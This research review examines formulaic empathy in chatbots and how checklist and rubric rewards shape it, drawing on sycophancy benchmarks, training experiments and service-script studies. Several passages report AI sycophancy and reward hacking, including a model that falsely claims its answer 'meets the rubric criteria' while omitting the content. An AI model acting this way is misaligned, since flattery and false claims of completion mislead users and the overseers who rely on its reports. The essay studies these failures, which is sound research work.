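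The size of the gap between people and models depends on which people are compared. Self-disclosure appeared in 68.2 per cent of the Reddit comments, 17.2 per cent of the graduates' replies and none of the models' replies in the first study. The template doesn't include self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with "That happened to me too" departs from it at the first tactic. The two human samples also used the ten tactics in quite different proportions, with a correlation of only 0.37, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between the older and newer models in each family.

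People with psychology degrees, when asked for their best empathic reply, wrote more like the models than forum volunteers did. The template may partly be a professional convention that models picked up from human text. But Gueorguieva and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the graduates used AI.

Comparing one model with 27 people is also a problem because GPT-4 Turbo wrote all 101 of the model's replies, so some sameness is to be expected. A single counsellor or call-centre agent might be just as repetitive over 101 replies. For someone who always talks to the same chatbot, though, the relevant measure is how repetitive that chatbot is.

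The template also differs from the checklist formula. The empty reply to the double charge, which opens with "I can hear how frustrated you are", uses paraphrasing, emotional expression, validation and assistance, in that order. Most people would call this reply formulaic, but it doesn't match the template, which requires advice, information or more paraphrasing after the first two tactics. Two replies can also both match the template without sharing a phrase. Gueorguieva and colleagues have good evidence that models repeat an order of functions, which is weaker than evidence that they repeat stock sentences. They studied only single replies, so their results don't show whether a model repeats the same tactics from turn to turn.

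### Readers liked the templated replies

In the same paper's first study, readers rated the models' replies as more empathetic than the graduates', which is awkward for critics of formulaic empathy. The 500 readers, recruited online, each read four to eight replies alongside the original posts, without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale of empathy, the graduates' replies averaged 3.71 and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The models' replies also scored higher on appropriateness. Extra length can't fully explain the higher scores, because Llama 3.1's replies averaged 147 words and the graduates' averaged 234. Other studies mostly find the same preference for machine replies.

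However, none of these readers had written the posts or was waiting for help, and a reply that looks kind to a third party may be of little use to the person it addresses. They also read very few replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may not see the pattern at first, but that it "will become noticeable after multiple interactions". They didn't test this, and people can notice a pattern without minding it, as they do with greetings.

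It is also unclear whether the template led to the higher ratings. Those ratings come from comparing models' replies with people's, which differ in many ways besides the order of tactics. About 40 per cent of the graduates' replies matched the template, so a more direct test would have been to compare the ratings of those replies with the ratings of the graduates' other replies.

### How often chatbots validate

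Gueorguieva and colleagues asked their models to be empathic, so it is unsurprising that 90 to 96 per cent of the models' replies in the first study contained validation. Evidence from ordinary advice questions is more informative. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 3,027 personal questions to eight models and compared the replies with people's answers. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's "face", Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

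One behaviour they counted was emotional validation, defined as reassuring the user and offering empathy without critique. The models did this in 76 per cent of answers on average, compared with 22 per cent for people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed a given behaviour. On a sample of 150 answers for each behaviour, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators more than 83 per cent of the time, which seems accurate enough for a gap this large.

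One person in the dataset asked how not to overthink it when people don't text back. The human answer advised the user to remember all the times they couldn't reply immediately, and to assume that friends are in the same position. GPT-4o opened by calling the anxiety completely understandable and telling the user they weren't alone. The human answer contains no validation, but it arguably does more to calm the person.

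Still, a frequency of 76 per cent doesn't show how much of the validation was out of place. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy without penalising empathy, objects that ELEPHANT's validation score flags any acknowledgement of feeling, even one that opens a correct and independent answer. The paper also tests cold replies written to get the lowest possible ELEPHANT scores. These pass as free of sycophancy, but most fail the paper's own test of whether a reply validates to the right degree.

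ELEPHANT's validation score in effect counts any validation against the model, whether or not it suits the occasion. A contact centre that awards a point for any acknowledgement also ignores whether it is appropriate. If a developer used the ELEPHANT score as a training reward, the model might well learn to be cold.

### "Take a breath"

Neither study measured whether recipients minded. In early 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant, then its everyday model, told them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling" and assured them that they weren't broken. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users on Reddit wrote that they felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut 'cringe' replies and improve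 answer quality* reported complaints that conversations felt like therapy sessions for someone in crisis.

OpenAI largely accepted the criticism. When it announced the replacement on 3 March in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it acknowledged that the old model could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

The post includes GPT-5.2 Instant's and GPT-5.3 Instant's answers to a user who asked why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not mentioned feeling broken. OpenAI called this opening unnecessary and unhelpful, and praised GPT-5.3 Instant for going straight to the answer.

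GPT-5.3 Instant still opened by saying that a lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco, including smart and attractive ones, and that the cause usually isn't something wrong with them. Later it added "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". Under Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook, its opening and the earlier model's would both count as validation, because both tell the user that the trouble is common. OpenAI had removed the irritating phrase but kept the tactic. This is a single pair of answers, but OpenAI chose it to demonstrate the improvement, so it probably doesn't understate the change.

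The change may also have been right. "A lot of people struggle with this" is about other people and doesn't presume that the user is distressed. "You're not broken" implies that she might have thought she was. In Goffman's terms, GPT-5.2 Instant was performing a repair when nobody had given offence or shown hurt. The complaints are therefore better evidence against comforting people who aren't upset than against comforting people who are. "Take a breath" is also an instruction, and none of the three checklist behaviours involves giving instructions.

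The complaints are also weak evidence of how common the reaction was, because people who liked the reassurance or skimmed past it had little reason to post about it. Entrepreneur states that the phrases had the opposite of a calming effect, but it bases this on the complaints, and nobody measured how calm users were before and after reading the phrases. Regular users had presumably seen these phrases many times, unlike the readers who rated Gueorguieva and colleagues' replies. Their annoyance fits the prediction that formulas become irritating with repetition, but they could have complained just the same if the phrases had irritated them the first time.

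### Tone changes before and after

GPT-5.3 Instant was one of several adjustments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.2 Instant got a more conversational default personality on 22 January 2026 and a more "measured and grounded" tone on 10 February. On 16 March, less than two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI cut back the model's teaser-style phrases, such as "If you want…". Both answers about San Francisco had used those words near the end.

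OpenAI continued the adjustments with later models. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), published on 5 May, it promised a more natural conversational tone, and in an update on 28 May it again promised more natural everyday conversation. In June, Gangwar (2026) reported a further change to the model's conversational style in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*.

By autumn the complaint had shifted to flattery. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's announcements, records an update on 29 October that made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. That day, OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

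These entries describe what OpenAI intended but include no measurements of tone, so they can't show whether the phrases became rarer. They suggest that removing stock phrases one at a time is slow. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Cheng and colleagues and Gueorguieva and colleagues both tested that model, so their percentages may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

### Where the phrases could have come from

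None of this evidence shows that a checklist reward caused the phrases, though the timing fits that explanation. OpenAI says that in October 2025 it trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of distress and de-escalate conversations. A few months later, users were complaining that its successor tried to calm them down for no reason. The training may have led the model to detect distress where there was none. But the complaints concerned a later model, and OpenAI's notes on tone don't mention a checklist or explain how the company scored replies during training.

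The tone has other plausible sources besides checklist rewards. OpenAI made the January change through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, so at least some of ChatGPT's tone comes from instructions rather than rewards. Models also learn from human writing, and in the first template study, people and models used the same tactics most often. Human preferences may contribute as well. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data developers use in training implicitly rewards socially sycophantic replies. That reward depends on which of two replies a person preferred, not on a checklist.

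Comparing versions of a model from different stages of its training could narrow this down. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies ELEPHANT to every released checkpoint, or saved version, from three training pipelines. The base models' results are less reliable because many of their replies were degenerate, and it's hard to judge validation in barely coherent text. Even a clean result would only identify the stage at which validation became common. To find out whether a checklist is responsible, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, reward only one for the items on the list, and compare what they write.

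## Training experiments that reward empathy or rubric items

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) came close to the two-copy experiment in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. The team, largely the same one that found the template in single replies, trained two small models to be more empathic and measured how often each repeated itself over a conversation. The reward came from a learned preference model, not a checklist. Experiments that do reward checklists come mostly from medicine and science, where the replies are meant to explain something rather than calm someone down, so any conclusion about empathy checklists has to draw on both kinds of experiment.

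### Repetition in real conversations

Before training any models, Zhan and colleagues looked at 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now old models, and compared them with 50 supportive conversations between people. A language model tagged each sentence for the ten empathy tactics. Its F1 score on human-written test replies averaged 0.80, but was only 0.59 for reappraisal.

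They then calculated tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the speaker's next turn. It was 0.27 for people, 0.50 for Llama 2, 0.52 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4. The chatbots therefore repeated a tactic, such as giving advice or validating a feeling, in their next reply about half the time.

The chatbots repeated more of their wording than people did, as well as more of their tactics. This matters here because stock phrases are repeated wording. The overlap in pairs of adjacent words between consecutive turns was 0.089 to 0.119 for chatbots, at least four times the 0.022 for people, though some of the overlap may reflect longer replies. Zhan and colleagues describe the repetition of tactics as invisible to standard measures of similarity, which is true of BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that was about 0.86 for both people and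 chatbots.

There is also a little evidence that users minded. Users rated the chatbot after 69 of the conversations, and those whose chatbot had higher average stickiness tended to be less willing to use it again (rank correlation −0.287, p = 0.017). Stickiness also correlated negatively with feeling successful, feeling engaged and having had a positive interaction, but these correlations were weaker (between −0.155 and −0.177) and not statistically significant.

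Zhan and colleagues call this direct evidence that repetition has consequences, which seems too strong. They tested eight correlations, four with stickiness and four with the number of new tactics, and only this one passed the usual significance threshold. It would not be significant after a standard correction for eight tests, or even for four. A hard problem could also produce both results, since a user who rejects one suggestion will probably get another, and may leave dissatisfied because the problem has no good answer. Still, unlike the ratings by outside readers, this evidence comes from people who were seeking help.

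### How much repetition to expect by chance

Suppose a supporter picks tactics afresh in every turn, with no memory of the last one, and uses all ten equally often. A supporter who uses k tactics per turn then includes any given tactic with probability k/10. Knowing that the tactic appeared last time makes no difference, so

expected stickiness = k / 10.

Longer replies usually contain more tactics, so they will have higher stickiness even if the supporter doesn't tend to repeat itself. The people in the comparison wrote about 21 words and used 1.97 tactics per turn, which gives an expected stickiness of 0.20, but their actual stickiness was 0.27.

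The baseline can be higher if some tactics are much commoner than others. The chatbots gave advice in 64 to 89 per cent of their turns and information in 63 to 80 per cent. Take a memoryless supporter who gives advice in 80 per cent of turns, information in 70 per cent, and each of the other eight tactics in 30 per cent. It uses 3.9 tactics per turn, so the simple rule gives 0.39. But if stickiness is calculated by pooling every use of every tactic, the common tactics count for more, and the expected value is

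(0.8² + 0.7² + 8 × 0.3²) / 3.9 ≈ 0.47.

This is not far below the chatbots' 0.50 to 0.56. The 80, 70 and 30 per cent are only illustrative, but they show that a chatbot could look very sticky just because it gives advice to nearly everyone.

Zhan and colleagues address most of this problem by comparing how often each tactic appeared after a turn that contained it with how often it appeared after a turn that did not. If a supporter's choice of tactic didn't depend on the previous turn, the two rates would be the same, however common the tactic was. The researchers report that the previous turn had limited influence on what people did next, but that the gap for the chatbots was dramatic. The chatbots' repetition in real conversations therefore seems to go beyond a general tendency to give advice.

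Even this comparison can't distinguish a rigid chatbot from a responsive one. Some users ask for advice in every message and others never do, so a chatbot that gave each user what they asked for would also produce a gap, with advice following advice in some conversations and absent from others. The people and the chatbots were also in different conversations, so the users they responded to may have wanted different things.

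### What an empathy reward did

Zhan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The quality reward came from PsychoCounsel, a model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to predict which reply in each pair was better. It gives a reply a single score and doesn't check whether particular sentences are present. The score still depends indirectly on a rubric, because PsychoCounsel's developers produced the preferences by scoring replies on seven principles of counselling.

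The test used 315 supporter turns from the human conversations. A language-model judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six questions, three about desirable behaviour (validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, showing understanding) and three about undesirable behaviour (unsolicited advice, talking about oneself, dismissing emotions). The judge's scores matched the median of three experts' scores about as well as the scores of the two most similar experts matched each other.

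The table gives the main results, with a chance figure calculated as tactics per turn divided by ten.

| Supporter | Words | Tactics per turn | Chance | Stickiness | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| *1.7B model* | | | | | |
| Untrained | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3.60 |
| Prompted with its past tactics | 66 | 3.63 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 3.89 |
| Trained on quality | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 4.42 |
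| Trained on quality and novelty | 171 | 5.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.54 |
| Trained on quality and breadth | 241 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.56 |
| *4B model* | | | | | |
| Untrained | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Prompted with its past tactics | 73 | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Trained on quality | 205 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Trained on quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
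| Trained on quality and breadth | 197 | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

"Untrained" here means without this extra training. Rewarding quality alone raised the empathy score a good deal, but it also raised stickiness, from 0.51 to 0.65 in the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the larger one. At face value, this is what critics of rewarded empathy would expect.

The chance column suggests that longer replies account for the whole rise in stickiness. Quality training nearly tripled the length of the replies and added about two tactics to each. The smaller model's stickiness exceeded chance by 0.06 before training and by 0.01 afterwards. For the larger model, the margin fell from about 0.10 to 0.01. On this baseline, the trained models had no more tendency to repeat themselves than before. The baseline is rough, since it assumes that all tactics are equally common, but these figures are hard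 to read as evidence that the reward made the models more rigid.

If every reply contains two-thirds of the available kinds of sympathetic remark, most kinds will appear again in the next one, and the person reading the replies will notice the repetition whatever its statistical cause.

In one example from the paper, someone exhausted after a promotion says that talks with their spouse turn into logistics, and that opening up is hard when they aren't sure what they need. The human supporter answered that last point directly: "Okay...let's keep talking and try to figure out what you need." The smaller model, after quality training, wrote a long paragraph that called the person's journey valid, praised their brave steps and added, "You're doing better than you think." Its offer to discuss how to approach the spouse or boss was specific to this person, but most of its praise would fit almost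 anyone in distress.

The empathy scores may not capture that difference. People averaged 2.90, lower than either untrained model. They may have been poor supporters, but the scale also favours open displays of empathy, even though it is graded and measures more than whether a behaviour is present. The judge's question about validation gives "You must be so angry" as an example of what to look for, and the question about understanding calls for paraphrasing. A short reply that shows understanding without stating it will score badly on both. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a distressed person would feel better.

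### A reward for changing tactics

To reduce repetition, Zhan and colleagues added a second reward for novelty and called the method MINT. It compares the mix of tactics in the model's new reply with the mix in the supporter's previous turn. If a reply contains cₖ sentences tagged with tactic k, the share given to that tactic is

Q(k) = (cₖ + 0.1) / (total tags + 1).

The added 0.1 prevents any share from being zero. P(k) is the same quantity for the previous turn. The novelty reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, capped at 5:

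D = min( Σₖ Q(k) log [Q(k) / P(k)], 5 ).

Suppose the previous turn had two validations and two pieces of advice. Each of those tactics then has a share of 0.42, and the other eight have 0.02 each. If the new reply again has two validations and two pieces of advice, D is 0. Replacing the advice with two questions raises D to about 1.2, and also replacing the validations with two paraphrases raises it to about 2.4.

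During training, the model wrote eight replies to each prompt. Zhan and colleagues rescaled the quality and novelty scores so that the lowest of the eight on each measure became 0 and the highest became 1, then added the two. They also scaled down the reward for replies longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The larger model's stickiness fell from 0.57 before training to 0.42, while its tactics per turn stayed almost the same, so shorter or sparser replies can't explain the drop. Its empathy score was the highest in the study. The smaller model's stickiness was 0.51, the same as before training but well below the 0.65 it reached with the quality reward alone.

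Both models gave much less unsolicited advice and asked people to say more in almost every reply. The larger model averaged 4.86 out of 5 for encouraging elaboration, so if the judge gave whole-number scores, at least 86 per cent of its replies got full marks. The model trained on quality alone averaged 4.85, so the novelty reward evidently did not change this habit. Someone who has already said what is wrong could find repeated requests to say more as formulaic as repeated validation.

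The formula has two weaknesses that might matter more in longer training. It compares tactics only with those of the previous turn, so a model could alternate between the same two sets and earn a high novelty reward each time. It also adds quality and novelty together, so one can make up for the other. Among replies of acceptable length, one with the best quality and worst novelty earns as much as one with the worst quality and best novelty. Neither problem is obvious in the results, perhaps because the quality reward was strong enough to prevent them.

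Prompting alone reduced repetition more than MINT did. When Zhan and colleagues listed the tactics used in the preceding turns and told the untrained models to prefer others, stickiness fell to 0.40 in both models. With MINT, it was 0.51 and 0.42. The paper nevertheless claims that MINT beat every baseline on both measures. The prompted models scored lower on empathy, but a developer who only wants to reduce repetition might try prompting first.

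Zhan and colleagues always gave all of these models the human supporter's earlier turns instead of the models' own replies, because the person's next message was a response to the supporter. The results therefore can't show whether MINT would keep varying its tactics with a user who was responding to it.

### Rewarding as many tactics as possible

Zhan and colleagues also tested a reward closer to a checklist. It replaced novelty with breadth, measured by entropy, which is highest when a reply spreads its sentences evenly over all ten tactics. The models soon learned to use nearly all of the tactics in each reply, with the smaller model averaging 8.57 and the larger one 8.83.

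Stickiness rose to 0.86 in both, as expected when replies contain almost every tactic. The empathy scores fell below those of the untrained models. Much of the fall came from the models talking about themselves, and the larger model's score for this rose from 1.08 to 4.23. The judge's instructions include "I have been in that position as well" as an example of this behaviour. Saying this is also one of the ten tactics, so a reward for breadth encourages it even in a language model, which has no such past.

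The breadth reward depends on how evenly the tactics are spread, so it isn't strictly a presence checklist. But it gave the models credit for including kinds of remark whether or not the person needed them, and the models crammed them in. This is the study's clearest sign that a badly chosen reward can make sympathy worse. It is also an extreme case, because few employers would ask an agent to use every form of empathy in every message.

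### Checklist rewards in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models directly on rubrics for medical and science questions. In their most striking comparison, they trained a medical model with rewards from a fairly accurate verifier, then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

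On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers rose by 1.07 in completeness but fell by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Presence criteria, which check whether an answer includes something, carried 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight in the items that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be irrelevant or wrong.

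The problem was worse with a cheaper verifier. As training went on, the model gained credit for rubric items it had previously failed. In the medical run, all three reference judges rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early on and 65 per cent by the end. With the better verifier, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A company that uses an inexpensive model to grade empathy might have the same problem, especially if the grader accepts any sentence on roughly the right topic. All the judges in these comparisons were models, so the results don't show what patients would prefer.

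*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a medical rubric. The model's coverage of rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on doctors' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, including one that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

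Length wasn't the main cause, since limiting the answers to a much shorter length left appropriateness at 27.1. The paper attributes the problem to the way rubric scores are added up. Before any training, it tested how edits to the original model's answers changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The double-charge example has the same structure, with sympathy as the easily added item and the refund as the key recommendation.

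The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group. This raised appropriateness to 36.8, still well below the untrained model. In the double-charge case, a group containing both an apology and a refund would deny credit to the reply that only sympathises. It would also deny credit to the reply that refunds the money without apologising, so it wouldn't help a company that wants agents to be free to skip the script.

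The effect also varied by subject. In general dialogue, which is perhaps nearer to customer service, appropriateness fell by a smaller 7.1 points, and two judges working without a rubric both preferred the trained model on average. In creative writing, appropriateness rose. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1 per cent of pairs and the other in about 90 per cent. The medical result is therefore not a reliable guide to how such training would affect apologies.

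### Claiming to have met the criterion

The most blatant reward hacking appears in *OPD Before RL*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026). They first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then trained it further with rubric rewards on science questions. The model increasingly described its answers as correct and complete while leaving out the content.

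One task was to write a derivation in statistical physics. The model wrote that the derivation had been presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks and gave 0.648 to another model's response, which contained actual formulas.

By the end of training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the first model's replies. When Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged replies and told it to ignore unsupported claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model, which in the early stage had made its own attempts while the larger model guided them word by word, had only 1.7 per cent of its replies flagged. Rubric rewards therefore don't always produce empty claims. The first model may have picked up the habit from the answers it imitated, and the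 rewards then reinforced it.

A criterion that rewards acknowledging a feeling is unusually open to this trick, because "I understand how frustrating this is" claims the understanding that the criterion is meant to test. A grader can check whether a derivation is on the page, but a transcript rarely contains separate proof of understanding, so an instruction to ignore unsupported claims would be harder for the judge to apply here. The instruction might also be wrong. If Goffman is right that an apology works by being said, then saying it gives the customer most of what they wanted, and no further proof is needed.

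### Changing the checklist during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a simple remedy for models that learn to exploit a fixed rubric. At each training step, they remove a random subset of the rubric items, typically 30 to 50 per cent, and calculate the reward from the rest. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them remains fair. A trick that satisfies one item then earns a reward only some of the time.

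Their results without dropout are perhaps more relevant to formulaic empathy. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger judge periodically graded the answers. The medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 per cent. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which Yang and colleagues call template scaffolding. On science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

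Yang and colleagues think generic rubric items are part of the problem. If "well-organized" appears in the rubric for many prompts, a tidy summary at the top of every answer will earn credit on all of them. A stock apology that passes on every complaint works the same way, and in this case the predicted templates did appear. The result is only analogous, because headings in a science answer are not sympathetic phrases, but it supports the theory's claim that a fixed checklist favours whatever works everywhere.

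Dropout raised the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 3 points on the medical test and 7 on the science test. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The larger science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with about half the rubric items removed. Removing similar items together helped a bit more, because a near-duplicate couldn't keep rewarding the same trick.

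Dropout probably wouldn't fix the four-item checklist for the double charge. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three items, so each step would drop at most one. Whichever item was dropped, the sympathetic reply without a refund would still pass all the others, and the plain refund would pass at most one. Dropout can spread the pressure across the items on a checklist, but it can't reward anything the checklist leaves out, such as the refund.

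### Rewards from simulated feelings

A developer could avoid checklists by rewarding the outcome, which in de-escalation means a calmer person. Consulting real people during training is slow and expensive, and exposing distressed users to an unfinished model would be unethical. RLVER (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), which Peisong Wang, Ruotian Ma and colleagues published in 2025, uses a simulated user instead and bases the reward on that user's emotions.

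This is formally an outcome criterion, but calling it "verifiable" is an overstatement. A developer can verify what score the simulated user gave, but not that a real person would have felt the same.

For *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to train an AI companion to sound human, so they built a reward model to tell human replies from machine ones. When the reward model saw only the reply, without the conversation before it, it came to rely on style. Training with this reward model produced replies that seemed human but made no sense in context. They describe this as a typical form of reward hacking.

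Like a pure presence criterion, this reward model scored replies without regard to what the user had said. Zhang and colleagues then added whole conversations to its training data. In some they replaced the last human reply with a machine's, and in others they replaced the user's final message with one from a different conversation. The reward model had to learn whether the reply fit the conversation. A grader of empathy could be trained on similar swaps to reject a kind reply that was written for someone else's complaint.

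Echo-N1 also has a separate reward for empathy, for much the same reason. Zhang and colleagues argue that there is no single standard for a good empathetic reply, because a remark that an expressive user enjoys may seem intrusive to a more guarded one. They therefore had a language model infer each user's personality and preferences before it wrote and graded possible replies. The conversations' original labellers checked the results. During training, a reply earned a point only if it was better than a middling reference answer. This makes stock phrases a less reliable way to earn reward, although it depends on the inferred personality being right.

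### Can phrases alone soothe a simulated user?

Simulated users are easier to soothe than real customers because they can't check a bank statement for a refund. They receive the refund only as text, just as they receive an apology. Unless the developers have given them a grievance that persists until someone fixes it, they may respond to both in the same way.

The simulated user also usually has no history of earlier calls. Signalling theory predicts that people will trust a phrase less after several calls in which it led to nothing. If each simulated conversation starts from scratch, the user can have heard the phrase before only within that conversation. Training would then not penalize a formula that annoys people only on their fifth call.

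*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents ServiceBench, a benchmark of 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, ride-hailing and delivery, based on public exchanges between customers and companies on X. The simulated customer first discloses only part of the story and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up.

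In the airline cases, 46 per cent of these customers walked away from GPT-4o mini, compared with 5 per cent from GPT-5. But it was not always clear why customers accepted. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 got the same average score for interpersonal treatment in those cases, and nearly the same score for the fairness of the outcome. Llama offered well under half as much discretionary compensation, yet 71 per cent of customers reached an agreement with it, compared with 53 per cent with GPT-4o mini.

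Llama's replies won over the simulated customers, but apparently not through extra money or what the judge considered kinder treatment. The cause could equally have been stock reassurance, a clear explanation, or a refund the customer was already owed, which doesn't count as discretionary. Acceptance alone is therefore an ambiguous reward, and Ng and colleagues sensibly grade the handling separately.

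The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest a cleaner test. Before training, a developer could add a sentence such as "I completely understand how upsetting this must be" to a reply that fixes nothing, remove the refund from a reply that offers one, and measure how each edit changes the simulated user's mood. If adding the sentence raises the reward by more than removing the refund lowers it, the simulated user is rewarding phrases, and a model trained on those reactions will probably learn to use them.

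### When guidance improved the handling of complaints

ServiceBench also has a result that goes against the suspicion of prescribed behaviour. Ng and colleagues gave agents no guidance, case-based guidance, procedural guidance, or both kinds. A judge scored the agents from 1 to 5 on interactional justice, meaning how well they treated the customer as a person.

| Agent | None | Case | Procedure | Case and procedure |
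|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 3.86 | 3.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.47 | 3.46 | 3.88 | 3.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.20 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.92 | 2.93 | 3.35 | 2.86 |

Procedural guidance raised the score of every agent by at least 0.4, and more of the simulated customers stayed in the conversation. The share who gave up on DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 11.1 to 2.1 per cent. DeepSeek offered slightly less compensation than before, so more generous compensation doesn't explain the drop. Scores for interpersonal treatment did not fall, which suggests that following a procedure doesn't necessarily make an agent sound mechanical.

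A procedure that tells the agent to find out what happened before proposing a remedy is quite different from one that supplies sympathetic sentences, but a rise in the score could come from either. The first kind would address a fault that Ng and colleagues found in their agents, which often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. When a language model handles complaints, a quick, formulaic offer of a voucher may be as much of a concern as a quick, formulaic apology.

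The gain is also less certain than it looks, because the procedure may have told agents to produce the behaviour being scored, which would be expected to raise their scores. GPT-5 was both one of the agents and the main judge, but self-preference is unlikely to explain the result, since any bias towards its own replies would apply with or without guidance and the other agents improved too. The agents were also not rewarded for following the guidance. A model given an instruction can still depart from it when a complaint is unusual, whereas training on a score makes the rewarded behaviour more likely on every complaint.

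Adding cases to the procedure removed most or all of the benefit. GPT-5's score fell back to 3.28, lower than with either kind of guidance alone, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than with no guidance.

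## Laboratory experiments on scripts, apologies and validation from people

Researchers have also tested scripted service, apologies and validating remarks on real people, mostly before companies used language models to answer complaints. A person delivered the words, often on the researchers' instructions, so these experiments are a reasonable test of whether prescribed words can calm anyone. They are weaker evidence about the effects of scoring speakers by checklist, because the speakers earned nothing extra for each phrase and most listeners met the speaker only once.

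### Noticing a script and minding it

In *Script Usage in Standardized and Customized Service Encounters*, Victorino, Verma and Wardell (2013) used videos of hotel service to test how customers react to scripts. According to a press release from Cornell University's hospitality research centre, *Cornell Research Study Advises Judicious Application of Service Scripts* (2008), respondents from across the United States watched a guest either checking in at the front desk or talking to a concierge. The employee's lines were heavily scripted, moderately scripted or relaxed, which made six combinations.

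*The Effects of Service Scripts on Customer Satisfaction* (Kwortnik and Withiam, 2013) reports just under 500 responses. Viewers could easily tell how scripted an employee was. At check-in, heavy scripting earned slightly better ratings than the looser versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the concierge, heavy scripting earned significantly lower service-quality ratings than either looser version, and the two looser versions did not differ significantly from each other.

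People can notice a formula without holding it against the speaker. A hotel guest expects the front desk to ask everyone the same questions. But when she asks the concierge for a restaurant that suits her, a recited answer suggests she won't get one.

The check-in result is less firm than the press release suggests. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 80 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

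A complaint may resemble either of the two encounters. A double charge is routine for the company, whose agent looks up the account, finds the second payment and reverses it, but its effect on the customer depends on her finances that week. She would probably mind scripted security questions no more than a scripted check-in, but a scripted reply to her account of how the charge has affected her might go down as badly as the concierge's script. The moderately scripted concierge did about as well as the relaxed one, though, so employers may be able to avoid this reaction without abandoning scripts altogether.

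The videos also differ from a complaint because viewers were judging service to someone else and the hotel had done nothing wrong. The scripts covered the whole conversation, so the low rating for the scripted concierge can't be attributed specifically to stock sympathy.

*Service Scripting and Authenticity* (Victorino, Bolinger and Verma, 2012) reports a later survey of 2,407 American hospitality customers about their own experiences. Almost half thought of scripts mainly in terms of how employees treat customers, and this group generally viewed scripted service negatively. About a third thought more about whether the job gets done, and they agreed that scripts help employees complete every part of it correctly. Kwortnik and Withiam add that respondents placed every hotel service, including concierges, above the midpoint of a scripting scale.

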